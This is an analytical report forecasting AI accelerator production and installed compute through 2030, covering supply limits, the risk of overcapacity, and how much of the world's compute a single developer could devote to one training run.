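The loss of compute is more than two and a half times as large if factories sit idle (22%) as it is if they keep making the old chip (8%). If the stock of compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, a developer could make up the 8% by starting the run about five weeks later, or the 22% by waiting just over three months.

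Continuing to make the old chip has less of an advantage over leaving capacity idle when the new chip is much better. If the new chip were 3.5 times as good per wafer, as Rubin is compared with Blackwell, continuing with the old chip would reduce the stock by 19% and leaving capacity idle would reduce it by 27%.

Blackwell's delay was closer to the case where the old chip stays in production. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reports that Nvidia extended Hopper's life and shipped more of it to make up for part of the delay. Nvidia's total revenue still rose from $30.0 billion to $35.1 billion and then $39.3 billion over the three quarters to January 2025. But some capacity was probably lost, since packaging output dropped as production moved from CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L, according to Wccftech.

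The financial cost of a delay depends just as much on whether Nvidia can sell old chips in the meantime. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, two quarters with no chips to sell would postpone or lose more than $200 billion of sales. If Nvidia could sell old chips instead, it would keep most of that revenue, and its customers would bear much of the cost because they would get less compute for their money.

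The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. With 2.5-fold annual growth, all the chips sold in the second half of 2026 would make up only about 3% of the stock available in January 2030. Losing all of Rubin's first two quarters would therefore have had little direct effect on a training run that year, but a delay to the later Feynman chips would matter much more.

A delay to Feynman would also be harder to make up for with older chips. Nvidia could keep making Rubins on N3 lines, but not on A16 lines built for Feynman, and the custom memory planned for Feynman might not work with Rubin. Other customers could take some of the unused capacity. If Nvidia kept a 65% share of the market and its competitors stayed on schedule, a two-quarter delay to Feynman would reduce the world's stock by 5% to 15%.

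## Forecasts of accelerator output to 2030

If accelerator sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 2025, the industry will sell about 1.3 billion H100e in 2030, or about 430 million if sales only double each year. Forecasters can choose between such figures by estimating either how much factories can make or how much buyers will spend.

### Two methods

A bottom-up forecast starts from the supply of components. Every accelerator needs logic wafers, packaging and memory, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Output is therefore the smallest of three amounts:

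output in H100e = min(logic wafers × H100e per logic wafer, packaging wafers × H100e per packaging wafer, HBM ÷ HBM per H100e)

Accelerator output is limited by whichever component is scarcest after subtracting what other products use. That component changed from packaging to memory during 2025, so a forecaster has to work out the limit separately for each year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and leading-edge logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

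A top-down forecast starts from money:

output in H100e = spending on accelerators ÷ price per H100e

Growth in output is then growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in compute per dollar.

### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI published a largely bottom-up forecast through 2030 that treated packaging and HBM as the limits on GPU production. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity had recently grown 30% to 100% a year, and the company planned to expand it 60% a year through 2026. One analyst firm expected HBM production to grow 45% a year until 2028.

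Epoch AI compared these rates with the industry's demand forecasts, after removing the part of the forecast growth it attributed to rising prices. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% annual growth in the number of GPUs. AMD expected 70% annual growth for data-centre chips through 2027, or about 60% in the number of chips. Epoch AI settled on growth of 30% to 100% a year in the production of GPU dies.

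Epoch AI then checked whether there would be enough wafers. It estimated leading-edge output at 100,000 to 330,000 wafers a month, growing 5% to 20% a year, or 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030. About 20% of those wafers would go to data-centre GPUs. The resulting world stock of GPUs could perform between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year, from which Epoch AI derived a median training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

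That stock equals 32 to 640 million H100e at the H100's 8-bit peak, or 80 million to 1.6 billion at 40% utilisation. The higher range fits the median run better, because Epoch AI gave that run 100 million H100e and assumed that no developer would own more than 40% of the stock.

| Premise in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity grows 30–100% a year | about 90% in 2025, with the same expected for 2026 |
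| GPU production grows 30–100% a year | TSMC projects 82% a year for accelerator wafers, 2022–2026 |
| Leading-edge wafer output grows 5–20% a year | about 25% a year for N3 and N5, before counting N2 |
| 10–37 million wafers by 2030 | about 40 million on the current path |
| 20% of wafers go to data-centre GPUs | 12% went to accelerators in 2025 |

Growth has been near or above the top of every forecast range. At 60% growth a year, TSMC's packaging lines would have reached about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but TSMC now expects around 130,000.

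The 40 million wafer figure covers 2024 to 2030 and assumes growth of 25% a year, which may be slightly high. Epoch AI found that TSMC's capital spending had grown 15% a year while its wafer capacity grew 8%, and calculated that 50% growth in spending would raise capacity 27% a year. The analysts' forecasts relayed by 张 put TSMC's capital spending at $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, which implies growth of 21% to 45%. By Epoch AI's relationship between spending and capacity, capacity would then grow 11% to 24% a year.

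The 20% share looks too low, even though accelerators used only 12% of wafers in 2025. If their wafer use grows 60% a year and total wafer supply grows 25% a year, accelerators will use 28% of all the wafers made from 2025 to 2030. If their use grows 80% a year, they will use 44%. The average would be 20% if their use grew only about 45% a year.

Epoch AI's starting point was also low. It cited expectations of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024, but companies sold 5.2 million H100e that year, most of them from Nvidia. Cumulative sales should reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026. If sales in 2027 only match those of 2026, the total will pass 80 million, the low end of the higher range forecast for 2030, three years early.

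*Trends in AI Supercomputers* applied nearly the same growth rates to the number of chips, and projected that 7.4 to 144 million would be produced in 2030. The industry passed the low end of that range in 2025, when Google, Amazon and Huawei added about 4.8 million chips and Nvidia sold at least 3 million more. But many of Google's chips were small TPUs, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total compute.

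The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. Those models can grow faster than total chip output because the leading companies can take a larger share of the world's chips.

### Forecasts from spending

Epoch AI has also made a simple top-down estimate. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has been growing about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year:

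1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Epoch AI gives the result as roughly 2× to 3× a year, since compute grew faster than this in 2025. In that year buyers spent $196 billion on accelerators and received 13.5 million H100e, at an average of about $14,500 each. Five years at the same rates would give:

spending in 2030: $196 billion × 1.7⁵ ≈ $2.8 trillion

price per H100e: $14,500 ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ $3,900

output in 2030: about 710 million H100e

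The result depends heavily on how fast compute per dollar improves. It improved by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate the same spending would buy 1.4 billion H100e in 2030, twice as many.

Rubin should beat the 30% trend at first. If Nvidia receives $60,000 to $100,000 per Rubin, including its share of the rack, each H100e costs $6,800 to $11,400, compared with about $17,000 for the B300. But much of this gain comes from Rubin's unusually large increase in 8-bit speed, which later chips may not repeat. So 30% is a safer assumption than 49% for the whole period to 2030.

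The spending assumption is harder to defend over five years. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual economic output, so spending $2.8 trillion on chips would take between 2% and 3% of today's output, not counting buildings, power equipment and networking.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion projected from the trend. If the trend continues, spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Growth of 70% in 2027 would bring that year's total to $1.3 trillion.

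TSMC expects its total revenue to rise 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Its accelerator revenue is probably growing faster, because the total includes slower-growing businesses such as phones. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that the company's earlier estimate of growth in accelerator revenue through 2029 may be conservative (EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026)). Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026.

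Some forecasters expected much less. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia (2025) predicted that the market for AI data-centre chips would grow from $207 billion in 2025 to $286 billion by 2030, or about 7% a year. Nvidia's data-centre business alone, which includes networking equipment, brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, equivalent to $430 billion a year.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, extrapolates past growth in the installed stock, which it estimates at 2.3× a year. It lists three main reasons growth might depart from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is developed, such as automated research.

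The table shows the 2030 output that each forecast implies, starting from 13.5 million H100e in 2025, if compute per dollar improves 30% a year. It extends every growth rate to 2030, although AMD's forecast ended in 2027.

| Forecast | Growth in spending or demand | Growth in compute | Output in 2030 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2025 | 7% a year | 1.4× a year | 70 million |
| TSMC, 2024 | 50% a year | 1.95× a year | 380 million |
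| AMD, 2024 | 70% a year | 2.2× a year | 710 million |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | – | 2.3× a year | 870 million |

*AI in 2030* also projects that the installed stock of Nvidia chips will reach 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s by 2030, equal to about 260 million H100s at their 16-bit speed. If Nvidia kept about two-thirds of the market, the world's stock would be around 400 million H100 equivalents.

### What the factories could supply in 2030

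Combining the supply estimates for wafers, packaging and memory gives a new bottom-up forecast. In the low case, the average accelerator made in 2030 does as much arithmetic as Rubin with the same amount of silicon, package area and memory. In the high case, it does 1.6 times as much.

| Component | Supply available to accelerators in 2030 | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
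| Leading-edge wafers | half of 10.2 million wafers | 640 million | 1.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | low: 260,000 wafers a month; high: 25% annual growth from that level after 2028 | 275 million | 620 million |
| HBM | all growth in DRAM capacity since 2025; trade ratio of 4 (low) or 3 (high) | 310 million | 660 million |

Packaging gives the smallest amount in both cases, 275 million and 620 million, which correspond to growth of about 1.8× and 2.15× a year from 2025. But packaging is probably not the hardest limit, because it is cheaper to expand and the table leaves out lines owned by companies other than TSMC.

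Memory will be harder to expand by 2030, and even the low figure depends on ordinary DRAM getting no additional capacity. Designers could compensate by putting less memory in each accelerator, which would reduce performance somewhat.

Output may not grow at a steady rate. If sales grew 2.5× a year for as long as planned packaging and memory capacity allowed, they would reach about 210 million H100e in 2028. In 2029, assuming a trade ratio of 3 and accelerators that match Rubin, HBM supply would limit sales to about 300 million H100e, and growth would slow to 1.4×.

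### Skilled labour

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They still think production could expand significantly from current levels.

*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, helps explain why such a limit could exist. It describes fab workforces as a mix of highly qualified engineers and scientists, experienced technicians and production workers. In production jobs, the bottleneck is often competence in a particular job, not formal education alone. If workers gain that competence mainly inside working fabs, a company that opens many fabs at once will run short of people who can train new workers.

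This would limit total compute only if companies cannot train workers as fast as they can build factories, and compute per worker does not rise fast enough to make up the difference.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. TSMC delayed production in Arizona to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 Wei called talent the biggest constraint on Taiwan's chip sector (Invezz, *TSMC's AI chip empire has a hidden weakness and it isn't water*, 2026). But TSMC has since brought forward production at its second Arizona fab, and says yields at the site are comparable to those in Taiwan (TrendForce). The early shortage in Arizona seems to have been temporary.

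The second assumption is weaker for accelerators than for chips in general. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that TSMC's workforce should pass 100,000 by the end of 2026, an increase of at least 19%. Accelerator compute can grow much faster than the workforce because each new generation gets more compute from a wafer and TSMC can shift wafers from other products to accelerators.

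The limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is also extremely high. An H100e running constantly at its 8-bit peak performs about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, so reaching the limit would take 16 trillion H100e running for a year. If sales grew 2.5× a year through 2034, all accelerators together could perform about 6 × 10³³ FLOP by then, less than 1% of the limit. Even growth of 4× a year would fall short. The argument by Negele and colleagues is therefore evidence against a far faster expansion than the current one, but gives little reason to lower a forecast for 2030. Labour shortages could still delay individual fabs.

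### Three paths to 2030

The sales projections in the table start from 13.5 million H100e in 2025. The figures for installed stock are based on the assumptions that installation takes one quarter and that buyers retire no chips.

| Growth in sales from 2025 | Output in 2030 (H100e) | Installed on 1 January 2030 (H100e) | First physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 100 million | 165 million | none |
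| 2× a year | 430 million | 360 million | HBM and packaging, around 2030 |
| 2.5× a year | 1.3 billion | 700 million | HBM, in 2029 |

Growth of 1.5× a year would not reach any of the three supply limits. If every accelerator matched Rubin, the 100 million H100e this path implies for 2030 would need about 1.2 million CoWoS wafers, which TSMC should already produce in 2026. Growth this slow would probably require a fall in demand or a major disruption to production. Sales are already ahead of this path. It implies about 20 million H100e in 2026, and companies sold about 12 million in the first half of the year. For sales to be only 100 million in 2030, they would have to grow by just a third or so each year after 2026.

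If accelerator output doubled every year, production in 2030 would need almost 12 times as much HBM as in 2025, assuming Rubin's memory requirements. About 11 times as much would be available at a trade ratio of 3. Production would also need 4.9 million CoWoS wafers in 2030, while TSMC would make 3.1 million at the rate it plans for the end of 2028. More packaging lines and somewhat better chips could close both gaps.

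If output grew 2.5× a year, the shortages would be much larger. Even if chips did 1.6 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Rubin, the industry would need 22 times as much HBM as in 2025, twice what is likely to be available. Accelerators would also need about 70% of the world's leading-edge wafers if compute per wafer rose 40% a year, and production could reach the limit set by EUV machines.

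Annual doubling is therefore the best single estimate of average output growth through 2030, but it may understate the stock available at the start of that year. If sales grew 2.5× a year through 2028 and memory supply then limited output to 300 million H100e in 2029, about 570 million H100e would be installed on 1 January 2030. Steady doubling would give 360 million, even though output in 2030 could be similar in both cases.

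### Why the methods disagree

The top-down estimate of 710 million H100e is above the whole bottom-up range of 275 to 620 million, mainly because it assumes prices will keep falling at their usual rate however much buyers spend. When factories are at full capacity, additional spending raises prices instead of output. If buyers spent $2.8 trillion in 2030 but factories could make only 430 million H100e, the average price would be about $6,400, not $3,900.

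Prices for scarce components have already risen, with some customers in 2026 offering twice the regular price to secure supply, according to the think tank IFP. The effect on accelerator prices depends on who absorbs the cost. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2025 spending was only about a quarter of what buyers paid for accelerators, so Nvidia in particular could absorb large increases by accepting a lower profit margin.

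Bottom-up forecasts can be too low because high prices lead suppliers to build more capacity. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Most published capacity plans also stop around 2028. The low packaging case assumes no growth after that date, but the lack of announced plans does not mean that suppliers cannot expand.

Bottom-up forecasts can also be too high if they omit a scarce component. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes shortages spreading from CoWoS to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. A top-down forecast does not need to list these parts, since a shortage of any of them should raise the price of an accelerator.

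The better method depends on whether demand or supply limits output, and for now supply does. All About Industries reports that Wei expects TSMC to be unable to meet AI demand fully for years. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing 3× to 4×.

Supply also responds slowly because a new fab typically takes three to five years to build. Most of the wafer capacity for a training run in January 2030 will therefore come from fabs that companies have already started building. Higher spending in 2028 or 2029 could still pay for packaging machines and outbid phone makers for wafers, but most new fabs would not be finished in time. This makes the bottom-up range the better guide to how many chips will be available for that run, as long as buyers still want everything the fabs can make.

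## Whether accelerator capacity could overshoot demand

In late 2026, buyers still want every chip factories can make. But memory makers have gone from shortage to glut twice in the past decade, and each time they cut their investment in new capacity.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

When chips are scarce, prices rise and suppliers fill only part of each order. Buyers therefore order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers and plan to cancel the extras. The industry calls this double ordering. Suppliers cannot easily tell the extra orders from real ones, so they build too many factories, which open years later.

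Suppose suppliers can make 100 chips a year and need two years to add capacity. In year 2, buyers' needs jump to 140. Buyers order 200 because they expect to receive only part of what they order, and suppliers start building enough capacity to make 200.

| Year | Chips buyers need | Chips they order | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | balance |
| 2 | 140 | 200 | 100 | shortage of 40 |
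| 3 | 150 | 200 | 100 | shortage of 50 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 200 | surplus of 40 |
| 5 | 170 | 170 | 200 | surplus of 30 |

High fixed costs make the surplus last. Say each chip costs $90, of which $60 pays for the factory and $30 for materials, power and labour. If the price falls from $100 to $50, the supplier loses $40 on every chip it makes. If it stops production, it loses $60 for every chip it would have made, because it must still pay for the factory. So it keeps producing, and prices stay low.

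Without double ordering, suppliers in this example would have built capacity for 140 chips and still been 20 short in year 4. A long lag causes a glut only when suppliers overestimate growth, and the resulting surplus is larger in a fast-growing industry. Suppliers that expect demand to double every year must plan to have four times their current capacity in two years. If demand grows 1.5-fold a year instead, they will have 78% more capacity than they need. An industry that plans for 10% growth and gets 5% will have only about 10% too much. But fast growth also clears a surplus sooner. If suppliers stopped expanding, demand growing 1.5-fold a year would absorb the 78% surplus in about 17 months.

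A fall in accelerator demand would hurt packaging most, because CoWoS lines have few other customers. TSMC could offer spare logic wafers to phone makers, and memory makers could move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, though that would push down DRAM prices too.

### The memory gluts of 2018 and 2022

Cloud companies bought heavily during the memory shortage of 2017 and 2018, and makers of PCs and phones built up large stocks of chips during the pandemic. Both times, buyers then used up their stocks instead of ordering more. The prices in the table are TrendForce's contract averages for a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip. The other figures come from Micron, whose fiscal year ends around the start of September.

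| | 2018–2019 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $8.19 in September 2018, $2.81 in December 2019 | $4.10 in September 2021, $1.30 in September 2023 |
| Micron's revenue | $30.4 billion in fiscal 2018, $23.4 billion in fiscal 2019 | $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022, $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023 |
| Micron's capital spending | plan for fiscal 2019 cut from about $10.5 billion to about $9 billion | $12 billion in fiscal 2022, $7 billion in fiscal 2023 |

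The price fell by about two-thirds in both cycles. In the second, SK Hynix cut its planned investment for 2023 by more than half, and by mid-2023 Micron was starting nearly 30% fewer wafers. Those cuts helped cause the memory shortage of 2026.

Memory is more prone to gluts than logic because memory makers produce standard parts that customers can buy elsewhere. TSMC makes chips to a customer's design, usually only after the customer orders them, so it is less likely to accumulate unsold chips, although it can still build too many factories.

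### How TSMC checks demand

Wei told analysts in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A fab that TSMC approves in 2026 may not reach full output until 2030 or later. TSMC begins working with customers on their chips at least two to three years ahead, so it has to rely on its own forecast of demand for the later years.

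In January an analyst asked Wei whether AI demand was a bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" too, because TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion and a careless decision would be a "big disaster" (TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the large cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found the companies "very rich". TSMC also looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems. Wei said he did not know whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row.

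These conversations may overstate demand, because companies that want more chips have an incentive to sound confident. Cloud companies had also begun asking TSMC directly for capacity. If Nvidia also asks for wafers to supply one of those companies, TSMC could count the same data centre's demand twice.

By October TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and Wei said the results so far were good, according to 张. These checks are a better test for double ordering than asking, because a company that orders the same chips twice is unlikely to build two data centres for them. But ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Construction delays could leave finished chips unused and make buyers postpone orders even if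 they still want the compute.

TSMC said in October that it saw no sign of slowing demand, even after allowing for customers' finances and power supplies, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*). TSMC's Wei sounded less certain about the gap between supply and demand. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The rising requests may reflect real needs, but double ordering could also produce them.

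TSMC's capital spending does not yet look reckless, because it is rising only slightly faster than revenue. It was about 33% of revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and will be about 35% in 2026 if revenue grows 44% and the company spends the midpoint of its $60–64 billion budget. TSMC has also erred on the side of caution recently. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and it now forecasts 44%.

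However, TSMC's pricing may encourage buyers to order too much. In June Wei told shareholders that TSMC would keep prices stable despite the shortage (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*). Higher prices would discourage some of the less urgent orders.

Competition may also be weakening TSMC's caution. In October Wei said the company did not intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. In December TSMC announced another $100 billion for American chip infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). Gluts often start this way, when each supplier expands to protect its market share and together they build more than buyers need.

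### Long contracts and the price of old GPUs

Buyers of AI compute would find it harder to back out than memory buyers did in 2018 or 2022. Like Micron's memory customers, AI developers have signed multi-year contracts. In March, Patel said that OpenAI rented the vast majority of its compute on five-year contracts, and that over 98% of CoreWeave's compute was on contracts averaging more than three years.

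Old chips have also held their value. Patel estimated that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run when the cost is spread over five years. In early 2026, some AI developers agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour, for two to three years, for H100s that were already about two years old. Patel argued that H100s had become more valuable because newer models do more useful work on the same chip.

In a glut, the H100's price would depend on the price of newer chips. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an H100 than for the same amount of computing on a Blackwell or a Rubin. Patel put that price at about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, half the cost of owning the H100.

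High rental prices show that compute is scarce now, but they are little help in predicting a glut. DRAM was still selling at its peak price in September 2018, just before the price crashed.

### Whether customers can pay

A long contract protects a supplier only while the customer can pay. Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest customers of the companies building AI data centres, and expected each to have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so each would owe $50 billion to $78 billion a year, or $250 billion to $390 billion over five years. OpenAI had recently raised $110 billion, which would cover less than half of its five-year total, and the rest would have to come from revenue or new investors.

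Revenue could cover the cost of compute if it keeps growing quickly. In Patel's example, Anthropic adds $60 billion of revenue over ten months and needs about $40 billion of compute to serve it. That leaves money for research, but revenue would fall short if the contracted compute arrived on schedule but customer demand grew more slowly than expected.

Investor confidence can change much faster than fabs can be built. In late 2025, many investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the compute it had ordered, and shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of its providers, fell. Patel said providers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months, then became eager again once OpenAI had raised the money. In October 2026, worries about funding and higher interest rates contributed to another fall in Asian chip shares.

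Some suppliers are also helping customers pay. Broadcom, for example, plans to finance chips for Anthropic and OpenAI. Supplier loans increase orders while credit is easy, which makes demand look stronger than the customers' own finances can support. Before the telecoms bust of 2001, Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company, largely so that Winstar could buy Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

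The large cloud companies are much better placed than Winstar because they have profitable businesses outside AI. But Wei's January check of their finances did not show whether their biggest customers can pay. Constellation Research's *TSMC* lists debt, overcapacity and dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as concerns about the expansion. If a glut comes before 2030, a loss of funding is a more likely cause than a lack of uses for the chips.

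### Longer projects and smaller steps

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly even without a glut, because it estimated that larger investments have longer lead times between planning a project and using the compute.

| Developer's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs | about 6 months |
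| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a fab | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new fab | 4–5 years |

The returns on a huge expansion are uncertain, so investors will probably pay for a tenfold increase and see how much money the resulting products make before deciding on the next step, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. But every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so investors have to wait longer for each result.

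Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would reach that amount around 2035.

The size of the delay is a rough guess. Epoch AI's main estimate is a year for every tenfold increase, but it uses eight months when discussing uncertainty and considers four plausible. Companies can also build quickly. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects normally take one to two years.

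The predicted slowdown has not appeared in 2026. By Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity in March and would more than double that by December. Investors seem willing to judge the next data centre by revenue from current models, without waiting for the previous expansion to finish. A developer also does not have to finance a whole fab, because TSMC can spread the risk over many customers.

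Anthropic behaved much as Epoch AI expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, limited its commitments because the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew later than planned. Demand then grew faster than Anthropic had prepared for, and it had to seek capacity at short notice from providers it would previously have avoided. Other developers may conclude that ordering too little is the bigger risk, which would make a later glut more likely.

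### Effects on the compute available in 2030

Fear of a glut and an actual glut would affect a training run differently. The table starts from a path where accelerator sales double every year and 360 million H100e are installed by 1 January 2030. The last column gives the share of the world's stock that a developer would need in order to have 36 million H100e, which is 10% of the stock on that path.

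| Path | Installed on 1 January 2030 (H100e) | Share equal to 36 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Sales double every year | 360 million | 10% |
| Cautious suppliers limit growth to 1.8× a year | 265 million | 14% |
| Demand stalls, and sales stay at their 2027 level | 195 million | 18% |
| Demand stalls, and sales stay at their 2028 level | 290 million | 12% |

If suppliers build less because they fear a glut, the stock of accelerators will be about a quarter smaller, and chips will remain scarce and expensive. A developer would have to outbid others to get the same number of chips.

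A glut would lower chip prices. If demand stalled after 2028 and the price of compute halved, a developer that kept its budget could afford 72 million H100e, or 25% of the stock. That is twice as much compute as it would have had if sales had kept doubling. If its funding also halved, it could still afford 36 million.

Developers with profits from other businesses, such as Google, would be best placed to gain. A developer that had rented most of its compute on five-year contracts in 2027 or 2028 would gain less, because it would keep paying the old price into the 2030s.

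An early glut would leave fewer accelerators to buy for a training run in January 2030 than a late one. If demand stalled after 2027, suppliers would have almost two years to cut production before the cutoff for that run, whereas if it stalled in 2029, they would already have made most of the chips.

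## The share of world compute one developer can give to one run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer, but that was only 10% to 15% of what was operating worldwide, and it spent about half of it serving users. The run share, the fraction of the world's installed compute that one training run uses, is therefore much smaller than the developer's own share:

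**run share = developer's share × research share × concentration**

The developer's share is the fraction of installed compute that one developer uses, whoever owns the chips. The research share is the fraction of that compute used for research and development (R&D) rather than for serving users. Concentration is the fraction of the developer's R&D compute that goes to a single run; the rest goes to experiments and other models. A developer that uses 10% of the world's compute, devotes half of it to R&D and puts half of that into one run has a run share of 2.5%.

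### What each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows each central estimate as a share of the operating total, which is 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
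|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

Together the five used between 38% and 51% of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running openly available models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

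The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate based on power.

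Anthropic's total is less certain because it starts from an estimate by OpenAI, a rival. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it also rents many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

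### Owning, renting and using

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

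The AI laboratories at Google and Meta can use only part of the compute their companies own. Google owned about a quarter of the world's compute, but its cloud business took half of Google's machine-learning capacity, and search, advertising and other products needed part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's operating chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%. Meta's laboratory used about half of the chips Meta had running, and most of the others ran systems that recommend content and advertisements.

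An owner, unlike a renter, can move chips from one use to another. If Google had given DeepMind every chip it had running, DeepMind's share would have been about 21%, assuming 16 million H100e were operating worldwide. But Google would have had to break its contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic, and take chips away from the advertising business that pays for DeepMind.

### How much goes to research

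Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its own users, a research share of 74%. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. In 2025 the research share fell to about half, or roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year. OpenAI's R&D compute still grew, because its total compute had quadrupled.

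Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on R&D, but rapid sales growth has probably changed that. In the second quarter of 2026, its compute cost $5.6 billion and its revenue was $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Subtracting those amounts from the half-year totals in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) leaves about $3.3 billion of compute and $4.7 billion of revenue for the first quarter.

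If Anthropic needs 30 cents of compute to earn a dollar of revenue, the research share of its compute fell from 58% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, and serving customers used the rest. The 30 cents is a guess. At 20 cents, the research share would have fallen from 72% to 59%. The share fell under both assumptions, unless serving became much cheaper between the two quarters.

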